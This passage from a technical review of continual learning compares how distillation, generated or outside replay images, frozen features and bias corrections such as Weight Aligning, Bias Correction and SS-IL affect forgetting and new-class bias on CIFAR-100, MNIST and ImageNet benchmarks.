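Adding the birds to the Places365 model lowered accuracy on the old task by 8.4 points with fine-tuning, 3.8 with distillation and 1.5 with joint training. Joint training uses the old images, so its 1.5-point drop roughly measures the loss from fitting both tasks into one network. The other 2.3 points of distillation's drop come from matching outputs on birds instead of scenes.

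MNIST is a clearer case. Joint training lost only 0.1 points, which means the two tasks hardly conflict, but distillation lost 7.3. Distillation prevented about 28% of the loss caused by fine-tuning, compared with 53 to 62% in the other three rows. Li and Hoiem expected this, because handwritten digits are unrelated to ImageNet's classes and provide poor indirect supervision for them.

The network matters as well as the images. When VGG, which is deeper than AlexNet, learned the birds with distillation, its ImageNet accuracy fell 8.2 points, from 68.8% to 60.6%. AlexNet lost 2.3 points with the same birds. Joint training lost 0.2 points with VGG, so the larger network had room for both tasks, but matching outputs on birds protected less of its old accuracy.

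The fine-tuning figures in the table include Li and Hoiem's warm-up of the new output units, which by itself protects the old task. Removing the warm-up lowered ImageNet accuracy after training on the birds from 50.9% to 42.5% for fine-tuning, and from 54.7% to 53.5% for distillation. Distillation's advantage is 3.8 points with the warm-up and 11 without it, so a comparison whose baseline omits the warm-up will make distillation look much better.

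### Split digits and scrambled digits

van de Ven and Tolias ran the same methods in all three settings, on two versions of MNIST, and repeated each experiment 20 times. In split MNIST, a small network learns the ten digits in five steps of two. In the task-incremental test the network receives the pair and chooses between its two digits. In the domain-incremental test it doesn't receive the pair and decides only whether the digit is the first or the second of its pair, which amounts to even or odd. In the class-incremental test it chooses among all ten digits.

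Permuted MNIST has ten steps. Each contains all ten digits, with the pixels of every image rearranged in the same random order, which changes at each step. The class-incremental test has 100 classes, because the network must identify both the digit and the rearrangement.

Two of the methods replay generated images. Both train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images like its training data, alongside the classifier. At each step, this generator produces imitations of the old digits, and both the classifier and the next generator train on them, so no real images need to be kept. One method gives each generated image a hard label, the class to which the old model assigns the highest score. The other uses soft targets, as in distillation. All figures are average accuracies in per cent.

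| Method | Split, task | Split, domain | Split, class | Permuted, task | Permuted, domain | Permuted, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 87.19 | 59.21 | 19.90 | 81.79 | 78.51 | 17.26 |
| Distillation on new images | 99.57 | 71.50 | 23.85 | 69.84 | 72.64 | 22.64 |
| Generated images, hard labels | 99.50 | 95.72 | 90.79 | 92.52 | 95.09 | 92.19 |
| Generated images, soft targets | 99.61 | 96.83 | 91.79 | 97.51 | 97.35 | 96.38 |
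| Joint training | 99.66 | 98.42 | 97.94 | 97.68 | 97.59 | 97.59 |

On split MNIST, distillation on new images almost matched joint training when the network was told which pair of digits an image came from, but scored only 23.85% when it had to choose among all ten digits. Fine-tuning scored about 20% because it assigned every image to one of the last two digits and got only those two right, so distillation improved on it by only 4 points. Some of the shortfall comes from setting the distillation target for new classes to zero, so 23.85% does not measure what normalising over the old classes would achieve.

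The scrambled digits are a harder case for distillation. Each step rearranges the images differently, so the new images have no visible relation to the old ones, and the old model's outputs on them are close to arbitrary. Even in the task-incremental test, distillation scored 69.84%, 12 points below fine-tuning with no protection. This is probably because the distillation term carries 90% of the weight in the loss by the tenth step, which pushes the new model to reproduce those outputs. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, does not rely on the old model's outputs on new images, and it reached 94.74% on the same test. On split MNIST in the class-incremental setting, however, it scored 20.01%, no better than fine-tuning.

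The two rows for generated images differ only in their targets, so comparing them isolates the effect of soft targets when the inputs are good. In the class-incremental tests, soft targets added 1 percentage point on split MNIST and about 4 on permuted MNIST. Changing the inputs while keeping soft targets made a much larger difference, raising accuracy from 23.85% to 91.79% on split MNIST and from 22.64% to 96.38% on permuted MNIST.

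That second comparison changes more than the inputs, however. The zero target is correct on generated images of old digits, so switching the images also removes the conflict between the zero target and the labels. The task-incremental test on permuted MNIST avoids this problem because its softmax covers only one step's ten classes at a time. Replacing the new images with generated ones still raised accuracy by 27.7 points, from 69.84% to 97.51%.

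On permuted MNIST, generated replay with soft targets outperformed methods that stored real old images, even when they stored as many as 50,000, or 500 for each of the 100 classes. But MNIST digits are easy to generate, and van de Ven and Tolias leave open whether the method would work as well for more complicated images.

### More varied inputs in the task-incremental setting

Li and Hoiem's method has a reputation for failing on long sequences of tasks. Oren and Wolf (2021), in *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning*, argue that much of this failure comes from old network designs and plain training images. They divided CIFAR-100 into five tasks of 20 classes and trained several networks with the same distillation loss, at $T = 2$ and equal weight on both terms. They measured forgetting as the average change in a task's accuracy from when the network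 learned it to the end of the sequence.

| Network | Final accuracy | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-like, with dropout | 36.6% | −39.9 points |
| AlexNet-like, without dropout | 56.6% | −1.8 points |
| Wide residual network | 64.2% | −2.0 points |
| Wide residual network, augmented images | 80.3% | −0.2 points |

Dropout switches off random units during training. Oren and Wolf explain that this weakens the distillation term in the new model, because the term then constrains weights at random, regardless of their importance for the old tasks. Removing dropout raised accuracy by 20 points, with no change to the loss or the data.

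Oren and Wolf varied the inputs directly by flipping the images, shifting them by up to three pixels and changing their colours slightly. They expected this augmentation to reduce overfitting and to narrow the gap between the images of different tasks, so that the outputs would match over a wider range of inputs. The second benefit is hard to see in the accuracy figures. Augmentation raised the accuracy of distillation by 16.1 points, but it also raised that of joint training by 13.0, from 72.3% to 85.3%, and joint training has no gap between tasks to close. The fall in forgetting from 2.0 to 0.2 points is better evidence, though there was little forgetting to begin with.

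With augmentation, distillation beat the best competing method by almost 10 points on this benchmark. The competing methods ran on different networks because none of them performed well on the wide residual network. On 40 tasks of five classes from Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, distillation still reached 78.6%, compared with 86.7% for joint training.

These results support using new images as substitutes for old ones when all tasks consist of similar photographs. But they are all task-incremental, and the same split of CIFAR-100 gives far lower figures in the class-incremental setting.

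### Adapting the old model to the new images

Szatkowski, Pyla and colleagues (2023), in *Adapt Your Teacher*, kept the new images as inputs and changed how the old model processes them. The change concerns batch normalisation layers, which most convolutional networks contain. These layers subtract a mean from each internal value and divide the result by a standard deviation. During training they compute both statistics from the current batch of images, and they also keep running averages for use at test time.

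In ordinary distillation, the old model's batch normalisation uses stored averages from the old classes, while the new model's uses the statistics of the new images. Suppose an internal value is 3 on a photograph of a wolf. The stored mean is 2, the current batch mean is 3, and both standard deviations are 1. The old model passes on 1 and the new model passes on 0, although their weights are identical. The distillation term therefore does not start each step at its minimum. Szatkowski and colleagues argue that training then changes the weights to compensate for the difference in statistics, which needlessly overwrites old knowledge.

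Their remedy, Teacher Adaptation, lets the old model update its averages on the new images throughout the step while its weights stay frozen. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a softmax over all old classes, averaged over three runs. The last column shows results with an added warm-up for the new output units, similar to Li and Hoiem's.

| Steps | Standard | Adapted old model | Adapted, with warm-up |
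|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps of 20 classes | 37.6% | 40.8% | 41.5% |
| 10 steps of 10 | 28.3% | 31.9% | 33.8% |
| 20 steps of 5 | 15.6% | 19.6% | 21.5% |
| 50 classes, then 10 steps of 5 | 30.8% | 33.2% | 34.7% |
| 50 classes, then 25 steps of 2 | 10.1% | 12.0% | 18.1% |

The first row is this report's running example without exemplars. Adaptation alone added 3.2 points and reduced average forgetting from 23.1 to 16.8 points. The model still misclassifies about three in five test images, so the remaining error is much larger than the improvement.

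To check that the statistics produce the gain, Szatkowski and colleagues also trained the old model's weights on the new images at a very low learning rate. Over ten steps this raised final accuracy from 27.5% to about 31%, close to the 32.2% from updating the averages alone. But when they trained the weights and held the averages fixed, accuracy stayed at 27 to 28%. Replacing batch normalisation with layer or group normalisation, which don't use batch statistics, doesn't solve the problem either. Both replacements reached about 22% in a comparison where the standard network reached 25.5% and the adapted one 31.4%.

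As expected, adaptation helped more when the new images differed more from the old ones. When the researchers added noise to the images in every other step, the gap between adapted and standard distillation widened with stronger noise. In another test, the classes came in turn from six datasets, covering human actions, aircraft, cars, birds, indoor scenes and flowers. Adaptation raised average incremental accuracy from 30.1% to 42.9% with 24 steps of five classes, but made almost no difference with six steps of 20 classes (57.2% against 56.0%).

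Adaptation can also lower accuracy. On 100 ImageNet classes, with half of them in the first step and the rest spread over ten more, it reduced average incremental accuracy from 57.9% to 57.2%. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute this to the large first step, after which the stored averages already resemble those of the whole dataset. In the same test with a sigmoid for each class instead of a softmax, accuracy fell from 56.2% to 52.1%. On CIFAR-100 in 20 steps, with a separate softmax for each step, final accuracy fell from 19.4% to 18.3%.

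### Unlabelled images from outside

Old images may be unavailable while other images are plentiful. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Class-incremental Learning via Deep Model Consolidation*, use photographs that belong to neither the old nor the new classes, and discard them after each step. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a separate model on the new classes alone, with ordinary labels.
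2. Run each outside image through both the old model and this new-class model, and record the logits.
3. Subtract from each model's logits their average on that image.
4. Train a third network, starting from random weights, to reproduce all of these centred logits under a squared-error loss.

The third step deals with the offset that old-class normalisation leaves free. Suppose the old model gives an image the logits 4 for leopard, 1 for tiger and 0 for bus. Subtracting their average, 1.67, gives targets of 2.33, −0.67 and −1.67. If the new-class model gives 2 for wolf, 1 for fox and 0 for train, the targets are 1, 0 and −1, and leopard has the highest target overall. Because the loss covers old and new logits together, it fixes the level of both groups. Comparing the groups still assumes that each model is less confident about images from the other's classes. If the new-class model gave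 the same image 6, 1 and 0, the target for wolf would be 3.67, higher than leopard's.

For CIFAR-100, the outside images were 1,082,340 downsized ImageNet photographs, excluding the CIFAR-100 classes. The method beat Li and Hoiem's loss and four kinds of weight penalty at every step size from 5 to 50 classes. With 20 classes per step, its average incremental accuracy was 58.1%.

The third network starts from random weights and learns only through the outside images, so the method directly tests which inputs can carry a model's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues replaced the ImageNet photographs with other collections. With handwritten digits, the network reached about 2% accuracy, where guessing gives 1%. Results with photographs of house numbers were also not competitive. Photographs of textures and of scenes, which are much more varied, were enough to beat the earlier methods. Quantity mattered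 less than variety. With 20 classes per step, 16,000 ImageNet images were already enough to beat Li and Hoiem's loss.

This last result partly answers an objection to the method. *Queried Unlabeled Data Improves and Robustifies Class-Incremental Learning* (2022) criticises the resources needed to train two models at each step and to distil on about a million images. The method can use far fewer images, but it still needs two rounds of training.

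In an object detection experiment, outside images helped much more when they contained the target classes. The network learned to detect ten kinds of object and then ten more, with images from the COCO collection as the outside data. Its mean average precision, a standard detection score out of 100, was 68.3. When Zhang and colleagues removed every image that showed any of the 20 classes, the score fell to 63.8. A distillation method without outside images, adapted from earlier work, scored 62.0, and joint training scored 74.7. Most of the advantage over the earlier method therefore depended on images showing the objects the network had to remember or learn. A collection from the web would probably contain such images too, but a user can't count on it for rare or private classes.

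Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Unlabeled Data in the Wild*, choose their outside images more selectively. From a stream of up to a million images, they keep about as many as the labelled training set contains. Of these, 30% are images on which the old model is most confident, spread evenly over the old classes, and the other 70% are a random sample. They include the random images because neural networks tend to be overconfident, so an old model may assign a high probability to an image unrelated to its classes. During each step, a separate model for the new classes learns to give even probabilities on the random images, which makes confidence a better guide for the next selection.

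Lee and colleagues also address the missing comparison between old and new classes. They distill from the old model and the new-class model separately, and also combine the two into one set of targets for the outside images. The old model's top class keeps its probability, and the rest is divided so that the other old classes and the new classes have the same average probability. In step two of the running example, with 20 old and 20 new classes, suppose the old model gives its top class 0.61. The new classes then get 0.20 in total and the other 19 old classes get 0.19, an average of 0.01 per class in both groups. This gives the new model a joint target for old and new classes, but the split between the groups comes from the assumption of equal averages, not from images that show how leopards differ from wolves.

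On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues report 15.8% higher accuracy than the best earlier method when they use outside images, and 4.8% higher without them. The outside images therefore accounted for more than two thirds of the gain. Their method also stores a small set of old images, so these results don't show how well the outside images would work alone.

### Images synthesised from the old model

The old model itself contains some information about its training images. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Always Be Dreaming*, use this to produce replacement images without any real data. At the start of each step they train a small generator network, which turns random noise into images, against four requirements:

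- The old model should classify each image confidently.
- Across many images, the old model should predict all old classes about equally often.
- The images should produce the same means and variances inside the old model as the real ones did. The batch normalisation layers have stored these values.
- Neighbouring pixels should be similar, as they are in photographs.

The generator exists only during the step. The method needs no extra storage, but the old model must have batch normalisation layers.

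Ordinary distillation does not work well on synthetic images. An earlier method of this kind, DeepInversion, did no better than Li and Hoiem's loss when the old and new classes came from the same dataset. To find out why, Smith and colleagues trained a network on two steps of ten CIFAR-100 classes each and compared the average features of real and synthetic images, scaled by their spread. Real images from step one were closer to real images from step two than to the synthetic images meant to represent step one.

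The network had learned to separate real images from synthetic ones. During step two, every old-class image is synthetic and every new-class image is real, so this distinction is enough to tell old classes from new ones in training. At test time, the network assigns a real photograph of a leopard, an old class, to a new class because all the real images in step two had new-class labels. This looks like recency bias, but the cause is the difference between real and synthetic images. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem because their third network trains only on outside images, so an image's source doesn't indicate whether it belongs to an old or a new class.

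Smith and colleagues changed the loss to remove the shortcut. The classification loss covers only the new classes and only real images, so this loss never trains the network to tell synthetic old images from real new ones. A second term keeps the network's features close to the old model's, with more weight on the important ones. Fine-tuning the final layer then separates the old classes from the new. Final accuracy was up to 25.1 points higher than with DeepInversion, and the method also beat several standard methods that store real images. Because the gain came from a new loss on synthetic images, it shows that such images can carry old knowledge and that a loss designed for real images can fail to use it.

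### Frozen features as a reference

All of these methods keep training the feature extractor and try to limit forgetting. *Rotation Augmented Distillation for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning with Detailed Analysis* (Chen and Chang, 2023) compares such methods with a much simpler one, which trains the extractor on the first step, freezes it, and stores only the average feature vector of each class. It assigns each test image to the class with the nearest average and needs no distillation or replacement images.

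The table shows average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100. The first step contains 50 classes, or 40 in the 20-step version, and the remaining classes are split equally among the later steps. Chen and Chang took the figures for most of the other methods from an earlier paper, so training details may differ.

| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 27.8% | 22.4% | 19.5% |
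| LwF.MC (sigmoid distillation) | 45.9% | 27.4% | 20.1% |
| Always Be Dreaming | 63.8% | 62.5% | 57.4% |
| Frozen features | 63.9% | 63.6% | 59.8% |
| Feature matching with rotated images | 66.5% | 65.3% | 61.9% |

Matching the old model's outputs on new images helped a good deal over five steps but hardly at all over 20. On Tiny-ImageNet in 20 steps, it scored 17.4%, compared with 21.6% for fine-tuning. Matching outputs on synthesised images worked far better, but no better than freezing the feature extractor.

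Chen and Chang's own method, in the last row, trains the extractor on each image in four orientations and treats each orientation of a class as a separate class. A distillation term keeps the features, rather than the outputs, close to those of the model from the first step. On Tiny-ImageNet in ten steps, this term accounted for most of the gain. Average incremental accuracy was 24.0% with neither component and 52.9% with distillation alone. Adding rotation lowered accuracy to 11.2% without distillation but raised it to 55.6% with distillation, where the rotated images served as additional inputs for matching.

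The test favours frozen features, because a network that has already seen half of the classes has learned features that also suit the rest. Chen and Chang acknowledge this and propose a harder benchmark with a smaller first step. When the new classes differ more from the old ones, freezing clearly reduces accuracy on the new classes. In Li and Hoiem's experiment with Places365 and the birds, frozen features kept all the old accuracy but reached only 22.5% on the new task, against 34.8% for distillation.

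## Error counts: confusion among old classes and bias towards new ones

Exemplars give the distillation term a few old images to work on. To see what the term then protects, Zhao and colleagues sorted the final mistakes in the running example. They trained two 32-layer residual networks with the usual 2,000 exemplars, one with cross-entropy alone and one with the standard distillation term added at $T = 2$.

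| Test images after step five | Cross-entropy alone | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Old class, correct | 2,640 | 2,674 |
| Old class, mistaken for another old class | 1,333 | 1,012 |
| Old class, mistaken for a new class | 4,027 | 4,314 |
| New class, correct | 1,686 | 1,617 |
| New class, wrong | 314 | 383 |

Distillation removed 321 errors in which the network mistook one old class for another, about a quarter of such errors, and added 287 in which it assigned an old image to a new class. The network therefore classified 34 more of the 8,000 old images correctly, but it misclassified 69 more new images, so final accuracy fell from 43.3% to 42.9%. With or without distillation, the network assigned more than half of the old images to the 20 newest classes.

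Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the old model having no wolf logit. Classifying a leopard as a tiger raises the distillation term, while classifying it as a wolf can leave the term low, so they conclude that the loss makes the network more likely to misclassify leopards as wolves.

This explains why distillation does not reduce old-new errors, but it explains their increase less well. Part of the increase may come from how errors are counted, since each image has only one top class. Suppose a leopard photograph has logits of 4 for leopard, 5 for tiger and 4.8 for wolf, where only wolf is a new class. This is an old-old error. If distillation raises leopard to 4.7 and lowers tiger to 4.3, the old classes are in the right order again, but wolf now has the highest logit, so the image becomes an old-new error. The count of old-new errors rises even though the network has improved on this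 image.

Comparing only the old-class images that each model assigned to an old class avoids some of this. The wrong old class was chosen for 33.6% of those images with cross-entropy alone and 27.5% with distillation. The two groups don't contain the same images, so this is only a rough check, but it supports the claim that distillation keeps old classes apart.

The counts come from one dataset, without a measure of how much they vary between runs. Wu and colleagues made the same comparison with their own code and found a small gain in final accuracy, from 39.8% to 40.3%, where Zhao and colleagues found a small loss. In *What Must Replay Preserve?*, Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs of one replay method on a ten-step version of CIFAR-100, so a gain or loss of half a point is probably noise.

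The counts show that the model fails when choosing between old and new classes, but they don't show why. Uneven training data, a skewed final layer and mistakes copied from the old model could each produce the same counts.

### What old-new errors hide

An old-new error also doesn't show whether the network can still tell the old classes apart. Hidekel and Raviv measured old-new errors and confusion among old classes separately. They trained a small network on the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and tested it on 0 to 4.

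| Method | Old digits assigned to new classes | Correct when choosing among old classes only |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 29.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.7% | 84.4% |
| Penalty on the most vulnerable output directions | 0% | 93.5% |

The first two networks have similarly poor ordinary accuracy on the old digits, at 0% and 1.3%, but the second kept most of its ability to tell the old digits apart. The test covers only old digits, so it doesn't show how many new digits the third network got wrong.

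Confusion matrices in other recent work show the same pattern. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026), a version of elastic weight consolidation learned the digits in five steps and ended with almost no accuracy on those from the first four, because it assigned them to the last step's classes. A result in *Data-Distill-Net* (2025) seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues. Plain replay was strongly biased towards new classes, and replay with soft-label distillation gave more balanced predictions. However, that comparison also adds a method for distilling the training data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the usual distillation term.

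### Why the newest classes win

Predictions are biased towards the new classes partly because training includes far more of their images, 500 per class in step five compared with 25 exemplars for each old class.

Zhao and colleagues found a sign of this imbalance in the final layer when they measured the length (norm) of each class's weight vector $w_c$ after every step. After step one, the 20 lengths were roughly equal. After each later step, the vectors of the new classes were much longer than those of the old ones. A logit is the product $w_c^{\top}\phi(x)$, so a longer vector at the same angle to the same features gives a higher logit.

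Wu and colleagues suspected that the final layer was at fault because its weights, unlike those of the feature extractor, are not shared between classes. To test this, they trained the network with distillation, then froze the feature extractor and retrained only the final layer on all the training images of all 100 classes. Final accuracy rose from 40.3% to 60.9%, so the original final layer had lost about a third of the accuracy the features could support. This is stronger evidence than an error count because the experiment changes one part of the network and measures the effect. Joint training reaches 70.1% in Zhao and colleagues' version of the benchmark, which suggests that the features account for about nine more points of lost accuracy.

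A simpler change of classifier has a similar effect. iCaRL ignores its trained final layer at test time and assigns each image to the class whose exemplars' average features are closest to the image's. Javed and Shafait (2018), in *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning*, cite a result with classes added two at a time, where this rule scored 57.0% and the trained layer 36.6%. They argue that the rule scores higher only because the trained layer is biased. When they removed the bias, either by rescaling the trained layer's outputs or by raising the temperature, the two classifiers performed about equally.

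Javed and Shafait also identify a source of bias unrelated to the number of exemplars. Suppose the old classes are whales and several land animals, and all the new classes are land animals. The old model gives almost no probability to whale on any new image, so whale is nearly absent from the distillation targets and the new model learns to avoid predicting it. *Distillation Techniques for Pseudo-rehearsal Based Incremental Learning* (2018) points out that the targets can also work against the new classes, because the old model's outputs on new images make those classes look similar to old ones even when they are not.

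To correct the bias, Javed and Shafait add up the targets that each class received during training, from both the labels and the old model, and divide the network's probability for each class by that class's total. This is equivalent to shifting each logit by a separate amount. They tested the correction by training a network on all ten MNIST digits and distilling it into a new one without using any images of five of the digits. The new network did poorly on those five, but after the rescaling it classified all ten almost perfectly. Hinton and colleagues had made a similar correction for a missing digit, but they chose it using the test set, whereas Javed and Shafait's needs only the training targets.

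The whale example matters for the methods that follow because a single correction for all new classes cannot fix a bias against one particular old class.

### Correcting the scores after training

Wu and colleagues replace each new-class logit $o$ with $\alpha o + \beta$, a method they call Bias Correction. They fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on held-out images because the network is trained on its few exemplars many times, so the exemplars' features cluster more tightly than those of other images from the same classes. A correction fitted on the exemplars would probably be too weak.

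The held-out images have to come out of the exemplars. Wu and colleagues set aside a tenth of them, which in step five is two or three images per old class, and use the same number per new class. Final accuracy rose from 40.3% to 56.7%, within about four points of retraining the whole final layer on all the data. When they held out 40% of the exemplars instead, accuracy fell to 51.2%, because fewer old images were left to train the features.

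Weight Aligning, the method of Zhao and colleagues, needs no held-out images. It takes the correction from the weight vectors themselves:

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{average length of the old classes' weight vectors}}{\text{average length of the new classes' weight vectors}}$$

After each incremental step, weight aligning multiplies the weight vectors of the new classes, and so their logits, by $\gamma$, the average length of the old classes' vectors divided by that of the new ones. If these averages are 1.5 and 2.5, then $\gamma = 0.6$. Take leopard and tiger as old classes and wolf as a new one. A leopard photograph with logits of 5 for leopard, 3 for tiger and 7 for wolf is at first misclassified as a wolf, but scaling lowers the wolf logit to 4.2 and the prediction becomes leopard. A clear wolf photograph, with 10 for wolf and 4 for leopard, ends with 6 against 4 and stays correct. A less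 clear one, with 6 for wolf and 4 for leopard, ends with 3.6 against 4 and is now misclassified. Overall accuracy improves when the scaling corrects more images of old classes than it misclassifies images of new ones.

Multiplying by a number below 1 lowers only positive logits. Multiplying by 0.6, for example, would raise a wolf logit of −2 to −1.2. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried clipping the final layer's weights to keep them positive during training. Most networks' features are never negative, so the logits then can't be negative either. The clipping improved accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes.

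The next table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100 in five steps. The two studies used the same benchmark but separate code.

| Study | Correction | Cross-entropy alone | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | None | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Weight Aligning | 50.8% | 59.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | None | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Bias Correction | not reported | 56.7% |

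By the end, distillation added 8.4 points with Weight Aligning and nothing without a correction. Without one, the network's low old-class scores hid this benefit. In the leopard example, distillation puts leopard above tiger, which helps only once wolf no longer scores above both.

Equalising the weight vectors during training worked less well. When Zhao and colleagues added a layer that forces every vector to the same length, final accuracy was 46.0%. They suggest that when the final layer cannot change its lengths, the bias moves into the feature extractor, where it is harder to correct because all classes share those weights. *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates* (2025) also rescales the weights after each step, and spreads its predictions evenly over five CIFAR-100 steps.

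The corrections matter more with more classes. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, learned in ten steps with 20,000 exemplars, iCaRL's top five guesses after the last step included the right class for 44.0% of images. Bias Correction reached 73.2%, Weight Aligning 81.1% and joint training 89.1%. Wu and colleagues also tested Bias Correction on 10,000 faces learned in ten steps, where it ended at 88.0%, compared with 65.6% for iCaRL. They attribute the larger gains to similar-looking classes, such as dog breeds, which are more often learned in different steps as the number of classes grows. Even a small imbalance can misplace the boundary between two similar classes.

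Ahn and colleagues wanted to include Weight Aligning in their comparison, but they had no official code and failed to reproduce it.

### How bias reaches the next old model

Zhao and colleagues argue that bias accumulates over the sequence because each biased model becomes the old model for the next step. The accuracy after each step fits this explanation. The table shows how many points of accuracy distillation added over cross-entropy alone.

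| Classes learned so far | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, no correction | +2.1 | +1.9 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, no correction | +3.9 | +4.3 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Weight Aligning after each step | +1.2 | +4.7 | +6.2 | +8.4 |

Without a correction, the benefit of distillation shrinks to nothing over the sequence, but it grew when Zhao and colleagues corrected the network after each step. These results don't isolate the old model's effect, because the number of exemplars per class also falls from 100 to 25 between steps two and five, so the imbalance gets worse even with a perfect old model.

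Ahn and colleagues gave more direct evidence by showing that the old model assigned the great majority of new images to classes from the most recent old step.

They then held the old model fixed. They trained a network up to some step using a single softmax over all old classes in the distillation term. From that network, they trained the next step twice, once with the same term and once with a separate softmax for each old step, which ignores how the old model divides its probability between steps. The second version was more accurate at every step from three to ten, and the gap was larger when the old model was more skewed towards its latest classes. Because both versions start from the same network, this is the best evidence that distillation can pass on bias, and not just fail to remove it.

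*FSC-Net* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a gradient argument that it calls heuristic. It uses two networks, and the second learns partly from the first. When the first network has just learned a new group of classes, it gives them most of its probability, so matching it reduces the second network's margin on earlier classes. In the paper's experiments, the distillation term made retention worse.

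### Separated softmax

Ahn and colleagues' method, SS-IL, tries to prevent the bias during training instead of repairing it afterwards. It uses separate softmaxes for old and new classes in the cross-entropy term, and one for each old step in the distillation term. It also puts a fixed number of exemplars in every training batch. With ten steps, each batch has 128 new images and 32 exemplars. Exemplars are the only labelled images of the old classes, and they would otherwise appear rarely.

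They tested it on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and on landmark photographs with up to 10,000 classes. The table shows average incremental accuracy on ImageNet in ten steps. Fine-tuning here includes exemplars. Balanced fine-tuning (EEIL) first trains normally with distillation, then a little longer on equal numbers of old and new images.

| Method | 5,000 exemplars | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
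| Fine-tuning | 38.1% | 45.8% | 53.5% |
| iCaRL | 47.0% | 50.5% | 53.1% |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 55.2% | 55.6% | 56.0% |
| Bias Correction | 51.3% | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| SS-IL | 63.5% | 64.5% | 65.2% |

SS-IL is well ahead, and it loses little when exemplars are scarce. When the number of exemplars falls from 20,000 to 5,000, SS-IL drops less than two points and balanced fine-tuning less than one. Bias Correction, which needs some of the exemplars for its held-out set, drops nine. With 10,000 landmarks, 60,000 exemplars and ten steps, SS-IL scored 51.9% and Bias Correction 46.5%.

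The lead looks smaller in a second comparison, where Ahn and colleagues combined each bias correction with each form of distillation, using their own training settings and 20,000 exemplars.

| Bias correction | No distillation | Softmax over all old classes | Softmax within each old step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 61.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Bias Correction's two-parameter layer | 53.6% | 63.3% | 63.8% |
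| Separated softmax with fixed batches | 59.3% | 64.5% | 65.3% |

Balanced fine-tuning with a softmax within each old step is essentially the EEIL method, which scores 56.0% in the first table and 64.8% in the second. The two runs differ mainly in training schedule, with 40 passes over the data plus the balanced phase in the first table and 100 passes plus that phase in the second. So most of the nine-point lead over EEIL in the first table probably comes from longer training, and the separated softmax itself adds about half a point over balanced fine-tuning.

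The form of distillation also matters less than the correction. Adding a correction to a network with distillation gained 7 to 10 points, while replacing a single softmax with a softmax within each step gained 2.1 points without a correction and 0.5 to 1.2 points with one. The smaller gain with a correction fits the view that a single softmax does harm mainly by carrying bias between steps, which the corrections also remove. Without a correction, distillation with a single softmax lowered top-five accuracy from 78.8% to 77.3%. The runs without distillation, in the first column, used a shorter schedule, so comparisons with them are less reliable than comparisons between the other two columns.

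Lee and colleagues had objected that a softmax within each step discards information the old model has learned about distinguishing classes from different steps. Ahn and colleagues' results suggest that, when the old model is biased, the bias that comes with this information does more harm than the information does good. The softmax within each step has only a small advantage once something else has corrected the bias, so the objection may still hold for a well-balanced old model.

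When Ahn and colleagues removed the parts of SS-IL one at a time, the separated softmax alone reached almost the full method's accuracy, though adding fixed batches made its predictions more even. With an ordinary softmax, fixed batches did worse than random batches and left a heavy bias towards new classes. Guaranteeing more exemplars per batch should normally reduce that bias, and they don't explain why it didn't. The number of exemplars per batch, 16, 32 or 64, made almost no difference to SS-IL.

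*Listen, Look, and Learn* (2026) still combines a separated cross-entropy term with distillation within each step, in a system that classifies video with sound.

### Which errors a single offset repairs

The corrections suggest a way to sort errors without counting them. If adding one number to the new-class logits recovers the lost accuracy, bias caused the drop. If it doesn't, the network has lost some ability to tell classes apart. Deng and colleagues used this test in 2026 on logit replay, which stores each exemplar with the logits the network gave it at the time and penalises squared differences between those and the network's current logits.

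Their main method, DER++, also trains on the exemplars' labels. The network's final layer has units for all 100 CIFAR-100 classes from the start, so the record stored for a leopard photograph includes a score for wolf, even if the network hasn't yet trained on wolves. Matching the leopard and tiger scores resembles ordinary distillation on old classes, but matching the wolf score limits how high a newer class can score on an old image, which the standard distillation term can't do.

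Deng and colleagues trained in ten steps with 500 exemplars and altered one group of stored scores at a time. They then added a single number to the logits of all the last step's classes. They used 500 images withheld from training to choose the number so that the network's average probability for those classes matched their true share, 10%. Adding it can't change the ranking within the last step's classes or within the earlier classes, so it corrects only confusion between the two groups. The table shows how many points each change lowered final accuracy by, over eight runs.

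| Change to the stored scores | Cost as trained | Cost after the offset |
|---|---|---|
| No matching for classes learned after storage | 14.9 | 1.8 |
| Those classes' scores all set to −2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Scores of classes known at storage swapped within each step | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Dropping the match on later classes did great damage, nearly all of it bias towards new classes. Matching those classes to a constant worked as well as matching their exact values, so the match helps mainly by keeping the newer classes' scores low on old images. Swapping the known classes' scores did less damage, but the offset couldn't repair it. The swap only reassigned values among the incorrect classes, leaving the correct class's score and each step's total probability unchanged. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' conclusion from their error counts that matching old classes protects the distinctions between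 them.

The result partly depends on the network. With two smaller networks, the first change scored 6.1 and 10.6 points below the full method as trained, but 1.6 and 0.6 points above it after the offset. The drop from swapping stayed between 3.2 and 4.2 points on all three networks.

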